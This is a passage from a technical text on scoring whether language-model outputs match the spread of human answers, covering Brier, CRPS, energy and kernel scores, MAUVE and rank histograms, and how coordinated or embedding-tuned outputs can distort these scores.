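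The correction is needed only for the model's outputs. Having few references adds noise, but it doesn't favour one model over another. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) works through a related case. Several methods estimate how often a model will answer a question correctly, and the evaluator measures the true rate from a limited number of attempts. Correcting the Brier score for the limited attempts subtracts the same amount from every method's score, so their order stays the same.

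### BrierLM

Exact matches are common for colours but very rare for long texts, so the two-output score must be adapted before it can test a language model on ordinary prose. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their model has no usable probabilities. The model generates a vector that stands for several tokens at once, then decodes the vector into text. They can sample from it but can't calculate its perplexity.

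Their metric, BrierLM, uses human-written text as the reference. At each step, the evaluator gives the model the real text so far and samples two continuations. It then applies the two-output formula to the next one, two, three and four tokens, treating each run as a single answer that either matches or doesn't. This gives four average scores, and BrierLM is their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) multiplied by 100. Each score is highest when the model's distribution is the true one, so BrierLM is too, provided that none of the scores is negative.

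To check the metric, Shao and colleagues calculated BrierLM and cross-entropy (the average log loss per token) for conventional models throughout training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was −0.966. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was −0.991. Both are negative because better models have lower cross-entropy and higher BrierLM.

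These correlations show that BrierLM can track ordinary progress in training, but they are weaker evidence that it detects collapse. The comparison covered conventional models at various sizes and stages of training, and both metrics improve as such models learn. It didn't include models whose outputs had become less varied through later training. The two metrics could differ much more on those models, because the log score's penalty for missing a rare answer has no limit, while the Brier score barely changes. BrierLM also scores at most four tokens at a time, so it could miss that a model tells the same story every time in different words.

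A conventional model with 849 million parameters scored 8.98, and the largest of the new models, with 1.82 billion, scored 8.53. These scores are not percentages of the best possible score, because even a perfect model would score well below 100. The highest possible Brier score is the collision probability of human text, which is limited because people often continue a sentence in different ways.

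### Which scores can be estimated from samples

The Brier score is easier to estimate from samples than the log score. Kimpara and colleagues worked out exactly which scores an evaluator can estimate without bias when samples are all that is available from both the model and the target.

If the evaluator draws n independent outputs, the probability of any particular sequence of outputs is a product of n of the model's probabilities. The expected score is the sum of each possible sequence's score times its probability, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n in the model's probabilities, whatever the scoring formula. Kimpara and colleagues also prove the converse, that n outputs are enough to estimate a proper score without bias if it is a polynomial of degree n. The same rule applies to references.

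The Brier score has degree 2 in p and degree 1 in q, so it needs two outputs and one reference. With a second reference, an evaluator can estimate the squared distance Σ (p(k) − q(k))², which is the output match rate, minus twice the rate at which outputs match references, plus the reference match rate. The distance is 0 for the honest model, 0.13 for the uniform one and 0.26 for the collapsed one. The ranking is the same as before, but a score of 0 now means that p equals q, so an evaluator can tell how far even the best model is from the target.

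The logarithm is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of outputs can give an unbiased estimate of cross-entropy. The same is true of the spherical score, because it divides by a square root.

Random sample sizes change this. The log loss can be written as an endless sum:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k outputs in a row all miss the reference, so estimating every term requires a sample size with no upper limit. One way to do this is to keep drawing outputs until one matches the reference. If the first match comes on draw K, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the log loss, because the term 1/k appears only if the first k draws all miss. This takes ten draws on average with the honest model and a green reference, but it would practically never end if the reference were a paragraph of prose.

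Kimpara and colleagues avoid the wait by drawing the sample size from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for random counts, with an average that the evaluator chooses. The sample can be any size, so every term in the sum can contribute. Their estimate has the right expected value and is finite for any sample.

That last property is awkward for the collapsed model, whose true log loss is infinite because it never answers red or green. Every estimate of that loss will still be finite. The expected value can be infinite only because extremely large samples, which almost never occur, would give enormous losses, so an evaluator who runs the test a few times will see moderate numbers. In Kimpara and colleagues' simulations, the estimates were consistently lower than the true loss.

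An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In a simulation with 10,000 possible outcomes, the average estimate for both the squared distance and cross-entropy came within about 10% of the true distance after roughly 90,000 draws. Two outputs per prompt are enough to give a model the right incentive, but a precise measurement needs many more draws, spread over many prompts.

### Outputs that depend on each other

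The main way to game the two-output score is to make the outputs differ on purpose. A model that always produces the pair "blue, red" never gets a deduction, because its outputs never match each other. One of them matches the reference whenever a person answers blue or red, which is 90% of the time. The pair therefore scores 0.90, while the honest model scores 0.46, the highest score possible for a model that samples its outputs independently.

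The score can go wrong even when each output, taken alone, has exactly the right distribution. A sampler could give blue 60%, red 30% and green 10% in both positions, but arrange the draws so the two outputs match only 20% of the time. Each output would still match the reference 46% of the time, so the score would be 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72. If the second output were always a copy of the first, the score would be 0.92 − 1 = −0.08. These samplers differ from the honest model only in how the two draws are related, so the score no longer measures p.

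An LLM's outputs can easily depend on each other. If an evaluator asks for two colours in one reply, or asks again in the same conversation, the first answer is in the model's context and can make the model less likely to repeat it. Each output must therefore come from a separate request that contains only the original prompt. Each request also needs a different random seed, because reusing one can produce copies.

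Some new samplers deliberately make their samples depend on one another to increase variety. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that pressing "regenerate" ten times often gives ten versions of the same idea. Its method, PoolDPP, draws a large pool of candidate texts and selects a small set from it. It represents each text as an arrow, with direction standing for meaning and length for quality. The probability of selecting a set is proportional to the squared volume that its arrows span, which is a determinant, so the technique is called determinantal sampling. Arrows that point in different directions span a large volume, which favors varied sets, and a set containing two copies of the same text is never selected because its volume is zero.

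In the colour example, a sampler of this kind would raise every varied model's score. If the three colours count as completely different in meaning, and each colour's quality is the probability the model gives it, the honest model would produce blue and red 67% of the time, blue and green 22%, and red and green 11%. Its score would rise from 0.46 to 0.80 with no change in p. The uniform model would score 0.67, beating the 0.46 of an honest model that samples independently.

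Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, generate several answers in parallel and make a token less likely in one answer if other answers already have it in the same position. They use the answers to solve mathematics problems by majority vote. On a set of school-level problems, ten such answers reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for ten independent ones. But because the answers depend on each other, a fair score for independent outputs would give misleading results for such a set.

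A different fair score can be designed for dependent outputs only in some cases. Ferro considers yes-or-no events and ensembles of interchangeable members. If every pair of members has the same known correlation, whatever the event's probability, a modified Brier score is fair. For another simple form of dependence between two members, Ferro proves that only trivial fair scores exist. Even when a useful fair score exists, the evaluator must know the form and strength of the dependence beforehand, because estimating it from the ensemble under test makes the score unfair.

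A model can learn to exploit dependence between samples without anyone intending it. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, trained neural networks to correct temperature forecasts, using the adjusted CRPS as the training objective. One network used all the members of an ensemble to correct each one. When trained on nine members, it scored slightly better than a network that corrected each member separately, but its ensembles were over-dispersed, with a spread about 20% larger than the forecast error. With three members, its score improved much further and the spread rose to 2.8 times the error. The nine-member network's better score was also misleading. When Roberts applied that network to 100-member ensembles and set aside its correction of average temperatures, the forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones. The network that corrected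 members separately stayed reliable at either size.

This problem affects fair scores more than plug-in scores, as Roberts also points out, because fair scores give more weight to the differences between members. In the colour example, switching from honest sampling to the fixed pair "blue, red" improves the fair score by 0.44 and the plug-in score by 0.21. An evaluator who can't control how the outputs were generated may therefore make the problem worse by applying the correction.

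Helcig and Jaggi note that if outputs are independent, two outputs from the same set should agree as often, on average, as two outputs from different sets. An evaluator can check this by requesting several sets for the same prompt and comparing the two rates. For the model that always lists blue and red, the agreement rate is 0% within a set and 50% between sets. A clear gap like this rules out independence, but equal rates don't prove it. The safest approach is to take only one output from each request, so that the model can't coordinate outputs within a set.

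### When the finite set is what matters

The fair score evaluates the distribution behind the outputs, but some users only use a fixed number of outputs. Suppose a company always asks a model the same survey question ten times and reports the share of each answer as its estimate of public opinion. Those shares are the forecast, and a plug-in score measures how good they are. Siegert and colleagues make this distinction for weather forecasts, where a model developer usually wants to know about the underlying distribution, while someone who acts on probabilities calculated from a fixed number of ensemble members needs to know how good those probabilities are.

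The plug-in score's preference for less variety suits such a user. With only two outputs, a single green makes up half of the forecast, far more than its correct share of 10%. Leaving green out gives a better estimate of opinion, even though the model then misrepresents people. But the user can't treat individual outputs as typical human answers, because the model was optimised only for the shares.

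Coordination between outputs is legitimate here as well. A set of six blues, three reds and one green exactly matches the proportions of people's answers, and its plug-in score is 0.46, the highest possible. Ten independent draws from the honest model average only 0.41, because their color shares fluctuate. The fair score is the wrong one for the coordinated set because it would give that set 0.52, more than any distribution can score on average by independent sampling.

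If the outputs are independent, an evaluator can test with fewer outputs than users will see. Ferro gives a formula that uses a small ensemble to predict the plug-in Brier score for an ensemble of any larger size M. When higher scores are better, the prediction is the fair score minus (1 − A)/M, where A is the share of output pairs that match. Five outputs per prompt are then enough to estimate how well the answer shares from fifty outputs would predict people's answers.

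## CRPS, energy and kernel scores for text

Longer answers rarely match exactly, so the two-output Brier score provides very little information about them. We can instead measure how far apart two answers are. Forecasters already do this for quantities such as temperature, where a forecast of 19 degrees is better than one of 5 if the outcome is 20.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Numerical answers are the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator asks people how many books they read last year, and a third answer 2, a third 4 and a third 6. The evaluator could grade a model by its absolute error, the distance between one of its answers and one person's answer. A model that always answers 4 has an average error of 1.33. A model that matches the distribution of people's answers, giving each number a third of the time, has an average error of 1.78, because it sometimes answers 2 when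 the person answers 6. Absolute error therefore favours a single fixed answer, just as exact match does.

Weather models trained on squared error have a similar fault. A storm forecast slightly out of place counts as two errors, one where the model put it and one where it hit, so a blurred forecast scores better than a sharp one. *AIFS-CRPS* shows that a machine-learned model trained on squared error loses fine detail over a ten-day forecast, while a closely related model trained on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) keeps it.

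The CRPS compares the whole forecast with the outcome:

CRPS(p, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the model gives to answers of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the reference is x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the bracket is the error of a yes-or-no forecast that the answer will be at most x. The CRPS sums the squared errors, or Brier penalties, over all thresholds, and lower is better. If the reference is 2, the honest model's squared error is 4/9 for thresholds between 2 and 4 and 1/9 for thresholds between 4 and 6. Each interval has length 2, so the CRPS is 1.11. A reference of 6 also gives 1.11 and a reference of 4 gives 0.44, so the average over the three references is 0.89.

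The same score has a second form that needs no integral, which Waghmare and Ziegel give alongside the first:

CRPS(p, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent outputs, and E is the average over the model's randomness. The first term is the absolute error, and the second rewards variety. The honest model gets 1.78 − 0.89 = 0.89, and the model that always answers 4 gets 1.33 − 0 = 1.33. The factor of one half makes the score proper. Without the second term, the best model would always answer 4, and if that term were not halved, the best model would answer 2 and 6 about 42% of the time each.

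### Small ensembles

An evaluator who has m outputs can replace both averages with averages over the ensemble. The plug-in CRPS does this in the obvious way:

plug-in CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Like the plug-in Brier score, this score compares each output with itself and so gives too little credit for variety. With two outputs, the honest model gets half the credit it should for variety and ties with the model that always answers 4. The best-scoring model answers 4 two-thirds of the time.

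| Model | Absolute error | CRPS | Plug-in CRPS, two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 2, 4 and 6 equally often | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 4 two-thirds of the time, 2 and 6 a sixth each | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Always 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The *adjusted CRPS*, or fair CRPS, averages only over pairs of different outputs:

adjusted CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m−1))) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with i ≠ j in the second sum

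With two or more independent outputs, its expected value equals the CRPS of p, so the honest model again scores 0.89 and the fixed answer 1.33.

With two outputs, the adjusted CRPS is the distance from the reference to the nearest point of the interval between the outputs, so any reference inside the interval gives a perfect score of 0. When a person answers 4, the pair "2, 6" therefore scores as well as "4, 4". Larger ensembles have a related weakness. Suppose every member except one equals the reference, and the last is a distance d away. Both terms of the adjusted CRPS then equal d/m and cancel, so the score is 0 however large d is.

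This is the lack of a training signal described earlier for fair scores. Weather models make it more likely because they often train with 16-bit numbers, which are so coarse that nearly equal values can round to the same one. *AIFS-CRPS* therefore introduced the *almost fair CRPS*:

almost fair CRPS = α · adjusted CRPS + (1 − α) · plug-in CRPS

For the single stray member, this equals (1 − α)d/m². The lower-resolution version of the weather model used α = 0.95 and four members, so the penalty is 0.003d. This is tiny, but it grows with d and so pulls the member back. An evaluator who only scores a model doesn't need this pull and should use the adjusted CRPS, which avoids the mixture's slight bias towards collapse.

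### Coupled members

The two-output case also shows how a sampler can exploit the adjusted CRPS by making its outputs depend on each other. All the answers people give fall in the range from 2 to 6, so a sampler that always produces the pair "2, 6" scores 0 every time, compared with 0.89 for the honest model. The pair "−100, 100" also scores 0.

Roberts works out a less obvious case with artificial forecasts of a single number. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. Each ensemble member has the same predictable part and its own independent noise of the same size, so the ensemble is already perfect and needs no correction. Roberts then applies a simple correction that rescales the ensemble's average and stretches the members' distances from it, choosing the amounts that minimise the expected adjusted CRPS. With three members, the best-scoring correction stretches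 the distances by a factor of 2.37. The adjusted CRPS falls from 0.564 to 0.446, although the spread is now 2.45 times the typical forecast error. With ten members the spread is 1.24 times the error, and with fifty it is 1.04 times. With two members there is no best correction, because stretching the distances further always lowers the score.

The members start out independent, but the correction couples them, since every corrected member depends on the average of all the others. Roberts trained a neural network on three members, and their spread reached 2.8 times the error. The network probably learned a more complicated correction of the same kind. Minimising the plug-in CRPS does not solve the problem, because although it kept the spread in line with the error, with three members it reduced the total variance of the forecasts to 69% of the variance of the observations.

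### Energy scores

A single number can't represent a text, but a list of numbers can. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to such lists, or vectors, by replacing the absolute difference with the ordinary straight-line distance, written ‖x − y‖:

energy score(p, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, with β between 0 and 2

For single numbers and β = 1, the energy score is the CRPS. In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) train a neural network with the energy score to generate possible paths of the German electricity price over ten successive periods. In simulated trading, using these paths earned more than using those from two established statistical methods. Shao and colleagues designed BrierLM for a language model that they train with the same kind of score.

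The energy score is strictly proper for 0 < β < 2 if the average distances are finite. At β = 2 it is proper but not strictly proper. The formula reduces to the squared distance between the reference and the model's average output, so models with the same average get the same score. In the book example, the honest model, the model that always answers 4 and a model that answers only 2 and 6 all get 2.67.

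This limit matters for text because many evaluators compare embeddings by cosine similarity. An *embedding* is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. If the vectors have length 1, their squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A score built from average cosine similarities is therefore the energy score with β = 2, up to a constant, and compares only the average vectors. Suppose half of the embeddings of people's answers point north and half south, while those of the model's answers point east and west in equal numbers. Both sets average to zero, so the model gets a perfect expected score. Taking the square root of each squared distance before averaging fixes this and adds almost no computation.

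### Kernel scores

The *kernel score* goes one step further and allows any suitable measure of difference h(x, y) between two answers, which need not be vectors:

kernel score(p, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′)

What makes h suitable follows from a short calculation. Let w(x) = p(x) − q(x) be the difference between the model's probability and the target's for each answer. When references come from q, the expected score of p minus that of q is:

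−½ Σ Σ w(x) w(y) h(x, y)

The score is proper if this is never negative. Since p and q each sum to 1, the weights w sum to 0, so the score is proper whenever Σ Σ w(x) w(y) h(x, y) is zero or less for every set of weights that sum to 0. Mathematicians call such an h *conditionally negative definite*. The score is strictly proper if the sum is also zero only when p equals q. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) uses the term "strong negative type" for distances that meet this stricter condition.

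Waghmare and Ziegel also state the conditions geometrically. A kernel score is proper if one can assign each answer a point in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that h is the squared distance between points. The expected score of p then exceeds that of q by the squared distance between the average points for p and q. Strict propriety requires that different distributions always have different average points. With cosine similarity, the points are the embeddings, and many distributions share an average.

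One can also start from a similarity k(x, y), which is large for answers that are alike, and set h = −2k. The kernel score becomes the average similarity between two outputs minus twice the average similarity between an output and the reference. Gruber and Buettner (2024) show in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* that the Brier score is a special case. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the average similarity between outputs is the collision probability and the average similarity to the reference is p(y). The kernel score is then Σ p(k)² − 2p(y), which is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

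### Why one reference is enough

Statisticians who compare two samples often use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), whose square is:

squared MMD = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′)

Here X and X′ are outputs, and Y and Y′ are independent references. With exact matching, this is the squared distance between p and q from the previous section. For any similarity, the first two terms are the expected kernel score. The third is the only term that needs a second reference, and it depends only on the target, so it can't affect the order of the models. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that the MMD is not strictly a proper score, because it needs more than one reference, though it has the same optimum as one. The energy distance is the distance-based version of the same comparison. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics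 in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that it is equivalent to the MMD once one allows general distances and kernels.

The squared MMD, which is 0 for a perfect model, shows how a graded similarity affects the score for paraphrases. Suppose people write "Blue.", "Red." and "Green." in the usual proportions, and one model names the colours in the same proportions but uses the wording "A common colour is blue". The evaluator gives two wordings of the same colour a similarity of 0.9 and different colours a similarity of 0.

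| Model | Squared MMD, exact match | Squared MMD, graded similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Right proportions, people's wording | 0 | 0 |
| Right proportions, other wording | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Always "Blue." | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The model with the right colours scores far worse than the collapsed one under exact match, but well ahead of it under graded similarity. It still loses a little for its wording. Raising the similarity of paraphrases to 1 would remove that loss, but the score would then no longer be strictly proper for exact texts. An evaluator who cares only about the colours would be right to accept that.

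### The procedure for text

For each prompt, the evaluator draws two or more outputs from the model, each in a separate request, and obtains at least one reference from the target population. A fixed embedding model converts these texts into vectors. The score for the prompt is the average distance from the outputs to the references, minus half the average distance between different outputs. The model's score is the average over prompts, and the evaluator should use the same prompts and references for every model.

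Suppose three outputs are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 away from the reference, and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 away from each other. The average distance to the reference is 0.8 and the average distance between outputs is 1.0, so the score is 0.8 − 1.0/2 = 0.3. If the model had instead produced the closest output three times, it would have scored 0.4, which is worse.

With several references, the evaluator averages the distances over all of them. The evaluator can also score people as if they were a model, by treating some people's answers as outputs and the rest as references. This gives a benchmark that no model can beat in expectation, provided the model's outputs are independent. Without a benchmark, a score of 0.3 is hard to interpret, because it depends on the embedding and on how much people's answers vary.

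Some evaluators prefer the Gaussian similarity exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which also gives a strictly proper score for vectors. They must choose γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If γ is very large, only identical texts count as similar and the score is close to the Brier score. If γ is very small, the similarity is close to 1 − γ‖x − y‖², and the score compares little more than the average vectors. The energy score avoids this choice because multiplying every distance by the same number rescales all models' scores equally. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) identifies which other similarities give strictly proper scores for vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere.

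### What Gruber and Buettner found

Gruber and Buettner tested whether the part of the kernel score that measures variety could predict which answers were wrong. This part, which they call *kernel entropy*, is the negative of the average similarity between a model's outputs, so it is higher when the outputs are more varied. They had OPT models, a family of open language models from Meta, answer 7,983 questions from the CoQA dataset and 17,943 from TriviaQA. For each question, they embedded several answers with a small embedding model and calculated the kernel entropy with a Gaussian similarity. An answer counted as right if it shared enough of its word sequence with the reference.

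In almost every case, kernel entropy predicted errors better than five other methods, including the entropy of the token probabilities, semantic entropy (which first groups answers by meaning) and asking the model whether its own answer was true. Kernel entropy needs only the generated text, so it also works for models behind a closed service. Cosine similarity did about as well as the Gaussian kernel, but a similarity calculated directly from the word sequences, without an embedding, did worse.

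These results suggest that embeddings capture differences in meaning well enough to be useful. Gruber and Buettner didn't use the kernel score to rank language models, so the results don't show that it ranks them correctly. Most of the questions also have one correct answer, so varied answers are a sign of uncertainty. But a good model should have high kernel entropy when asked to "Name a colour", because many answers are correct.

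Gruber and Buettner's experiments with speech and images show that variety alone can be misleading. A speech generator's outputs varied least for the sentences it handled worst. In an image experiment, they trained generators of handwritten digits on data in which only about 1% of the images were zeros. The generators' zeros collapsed after five passes through the data, but the variation between separately trained generators kept falling. All the error was in the gap between the generators' average distribution and the true one, so agreement between training runs is not evidence against collapse.

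### MAUVE and pooled collections

MAUVE, an older metric, also uses embeddings but compares whole collections of text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues designed it for language models that continue a passage of human text. Their paper *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2023) describes a family of such metrics, the first of which appeared in 2021. The evaluator embeds a large collection of human texts and a large collection of model texts, clusters all the vectors, and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster.

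MAUVE then mixes the two sets of shares in every proportion and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each original set from each mixture. Plotting the two divergences against each other gives a curve. One divergence rises when the model produces texts that people rarely write, and the other rises when people write texts that the model rarely produces. The score is the area under the rescaled curve, which is 1 for identical collections and lower for different ones.

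Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE agreed with human judgements of quality and that the embedding was crucial. Embeddings from most language models worked, as did much simpler word vectors, but methods based on raw strings missed known differences between models. This supports using embeddings in kernel scores too. The number of clusters is a compromise, because too few hide differences and too many leave too few texts in each cluster.

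MAUVE's main weakness for measuring calibrated diversity is that it pools answers across prompts. Suppose people answer each of ten differently worded requests for a colour with blue 60% of the time, red 30% and green 10%. A model that always answers blue to six of the requests, red to three and green to one matches these proportions once its answers are pooled. If the evaluator embeds only the answers, MAUVE gives this model a perfect score even though it never varies its answer to any request. Scoring each request separately with the exact-match kernel gives it an average squared MMD of 0.54, worse than the 0.26 for a model that answers blue to every request. Embedding the prompt with the answer helps only if the clusters are fine enough to separate the prompts.

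### What the embedding leaves out

A kernel score on embeddings is at best strictly proper for the distribution of vectors. If an embedding gave "red" and "green" the same vector, a model that answered blue 60% of the time and green 40% would tie with the honest model, even though it never answered red. Sampling more outputs or adding prompts would not separate them. Likewise, if an embedding gives the formal and casual versions of an answer the same vector, a model can write everything in one register without scoring worse.

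Real embeddings rarely give different texts the same vector, so strict propriety may hold in theory, but in practice the sizes of the distances matter more. Suppose people always answer "Take two tablets", and the embedding of "Take ten tablets" has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to that answer, a distance of 0.2. A correct paraphrase might have a similarity of 0.90, a distance of 0.45. A model that always gives the wrong dose then gets a better energy score than one that always paraphrases the right dose. Before relying on an embedding, an evaluator should collect pairs of answers that differ in ways that matter and pairs that differ only in wording, and check that the embedding puts the first kind further apart. Where a few facts matter most, it is safer to extract them from the text and score them directly, with the CRPS for numbers and the Brier score for categories.

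### Many dimensions

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and distances between long vectors are only weakly sensitive to dependence between their coordinates. Suppose a reply consists of two digits, each 0 or 1, and people write 00 half of the time and 11 the other half. A model that picks each digit independently writes 01 or 10 half of the time, which people never do. Adding up a separate CRPS for each digit doesn't detect this error, because each digit alone has the right distribution. The energy score with β = 1 detects it easily, giving 0.43 for this model and 0.35 for one that matches people's distribution, a difference of 21%.

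If the reply has a hundred digits in fifty such pairs, the difference shrinks to about 0.1%. The squared distance sums over all hundred digits and is nearly the same for any two replies, whether or not the digits within each pair agree. Errors in the proportions remain easier to detect. A model whose pairs always agree, but which writes the digit 1 with probability 0.6, does 4% worse than a model with the correct distribution when there is one pair, and still 2% worse when there are fifty.

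Weather forecasters have tried to restore sensitivity by scoring small regions. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* compares a model trained on a CRPS at each grid point with one trained on an energy score for the whole globe and one trained on energy scores for small neighbourhoods. Overall skill was similar, but in the tropics the model trained on the global score did somewhat worse than the CRPS model, and the neighbourhood model did somewhat better. The neighbourhood score alone may not be strictly proper, because two distributions can agree in every neighbourhood and differ in how distant places vary together, so the neighbourhood model's training also included the global score with a small weight. An evaluator of long texts could similarly score the embedding of each paragraph and add a score for the whole text.

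Training on an energy score also doesn't guarantee calibration, even though the score is strictly proper, because training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, trained models to reconstruct images from incomplete and noisy measurements. Adding an energy score or a per-pixel CRPS to the training improved calibration, but the models remained overconfident on most of the problems. In a simplified example, they found that the energy score changed little with the spread of the outputs when the average output was wrong, so noisy training steps were less likely to correct the spread.

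### Writing for the embedding

The kernel score depends on a text only through its vector, so nonsense with the right vector scores as well as good prose. An operator who knows the embedding can search for such nonsense or train a model against the score, and training may produce it even if no one intends that. For example, a model might learn to add a meaningless phrase to its answers that moves their vectors closer to those of human answers.

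Because the score is proper, no model can have a better expected score than one that matches the human distribution q exactly, provided that the outputs are independent and the references are fresh draws from q. A bad model can therefore tie with that model by tailoring its outputs to the embedding, but it can't beat it. This guarantee fails if the model has seen the references, since it can then target those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

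The best defence is to score the final model on unreleased references, with an embedding that was not used in its training. If a model improves a lot on the training embedding and hardly at all on the new one, it has probably learned to exploit the first. An evaluator can also add up scores from several embeddings, which keeps the total proper and forces an operator to exploit all of them at once. But embedding models are often trained on similar data and may share the same weaknesses, so someone should still read a sample of the outputs.

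## Rank histograms and other checks of spread

A score ranks models but doesn't show what is wrong with them. A poor energy score could mean that a model's answers are too alike, too varied or otherwise unlike people's, and each fault needs a different remedy. Weather forecasters diagnose such faults with a chart called the *rank histogram*. Other checks compare only the amount of variation.

### How a rank histogram works

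For each prompt, the evaluator draws m outputs and one reference, expresses each as a number, and sorts all m + 1 numbers from lowest to highest. The position of the reference is its rank:

rank = 1 + (number of outputs below the reference) + (a random whole number from 0 to N)

Here N is the number of outputs that tie with the reference. After many prompts, the evaluator plots how often each rank occurred.

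If p equals q, the outputs and the reference are independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping the reference with any output then leaves all the probabilities unchanged, a property called *exchangeability*. Each rank of the reference therefore has probability 1/(m + 1), and the chart is flat. This holds for every prompt separately, so an evaluator can pool prompts on different subjects.

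Random tie-breaking matters when answers often repeat. In the book example, people answer 2, 4 and 6 equally often. If the evaluator always placed the reference below the outputs it ties with, the honest model would look biased, because the reference would rank below all nine of the model's outputs 34% of the time instead of 10%.

### Reading the shape

Suppose the references fall evenly between 0 and 1, but the model's nine outputs fall evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. A quarter of the references are below 0.25, so they rank below every output, and another quarter rank above every output. The remaining half have the same distribution as the outputs, so they add 5% to each of the ten positions. The two outer positions therefore get 30% each and the eight inner ones get 5% each. A calibrated model would give 10% in every position.

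This U shape is the usual sign of collapse. Swapping the two ranges makes the outputs too varied and turns the chart into a dome. A slope means the outputs are too low or too high on average. In the table's slope example, the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the references become steadily more common towards 1.

| Outputs | Lowest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
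| Too alike | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Too varied | 1% | 5% | 11% | 15% | 18% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Too low | 2% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 18% |

The rank histogram can also reveal outputs that depend on each other. In the book example, the sampler that always produces the pair "2, 6" gets a perfect adjusted CRPS, but its histogram is a steep dome, with the reference in the middle position 67% of the time instead of 33%. Other kinds of dependence do not show up in it. For example, if references fall evenly between 0 and 1, nine outputs fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give a perfectly flat histogram.

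With few prompts, even a calibrated model's rank histogram looks uneven. If 100 references are spread over ten positions, each position should get about 10, but counts of 7 or 13 are normal. Merging neighbouring positions makes a real pattern easier to see. The prompts should also be reasonably independent, since ten paraphrases of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions.

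Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend a test that the evaluator can stop at any time. The evaluator chooses an alternative to the flat chart, such as the U shape in the table, and keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each prompt, the evaluator divides the alternative's probability for the observed rank by the flat chart's probability and multiplies the total by the result. This factor is 3 for an outer position and 0.5 for an inner one. For a calibrated model, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow. Once it reaches 20, the evaluator can reject calibration at the 5% level. The model with the narrow range would fail after about nine prompts on average. In practice, Allen and colleagues estimate the alternative from the ranks seen so far.

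### Pre-rank functions for text

Most texts have no natural order, so a *pre-rank function* turns each answer into a number, and the evaluator ranks the reference's number among those of the outputs. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, apply this to whole temperature curves. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) uses seven pre-rank functions on 18 datasets of numerical outcomes. Allen and colleagues show that the method works for outcomes of any kind, and with almost any function that treats the reference and the outputs alike. It should therefore work for text, but the versions below are proposals, not established methods.

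The simplest property to rank is length in words. A U-shaped histogram would mean that the model's answers to a prompt vary too little in length, and a sloped one would mean that they are too long or too short on average.

Another option is to rank answers by their mean embedding distance to the other answers. This distance measures how unusual an answer is, so the histogram must be read differently. If the reference is too often the most distant answer, the outputs are either too alike or off target. If it is too often the least distant, the outputs are too varied. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same pattern using a measure of how central each curve is.

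The evaluator must compare every answer, including the reference, with all the others in the pool. If the evaluator compares each answer only with the outputs, an output's average distance includes its zero distance to itself. With nine outputs, this makes the average a ninth smaller than the reference's, even for a perfect model. Allen and colleagues tested this comparison on simulated forecasts, and the observation nearly always ranked highest, whatever fault the forecasts had.

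A judge's rating could also serve as a pre-rank, provided the judge doesn't know which answer a person wrote. A slope would mean that people's answers get systematically higher or lower ratings than the model's. But if the ratings are so coarse that nearly every answer gets 4 out of 5, random tie-breaking makes the chart almost flat for any model. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues saw this with an older pre-rank function that counts how many curves lie entirely at or below a given one. Their 15-point curves crossed so often that most of them tied, and severely miscalibrated forecasts looked calibrated. Prompts on which all the answers tie carry no information, so an evaluator can leave them out.

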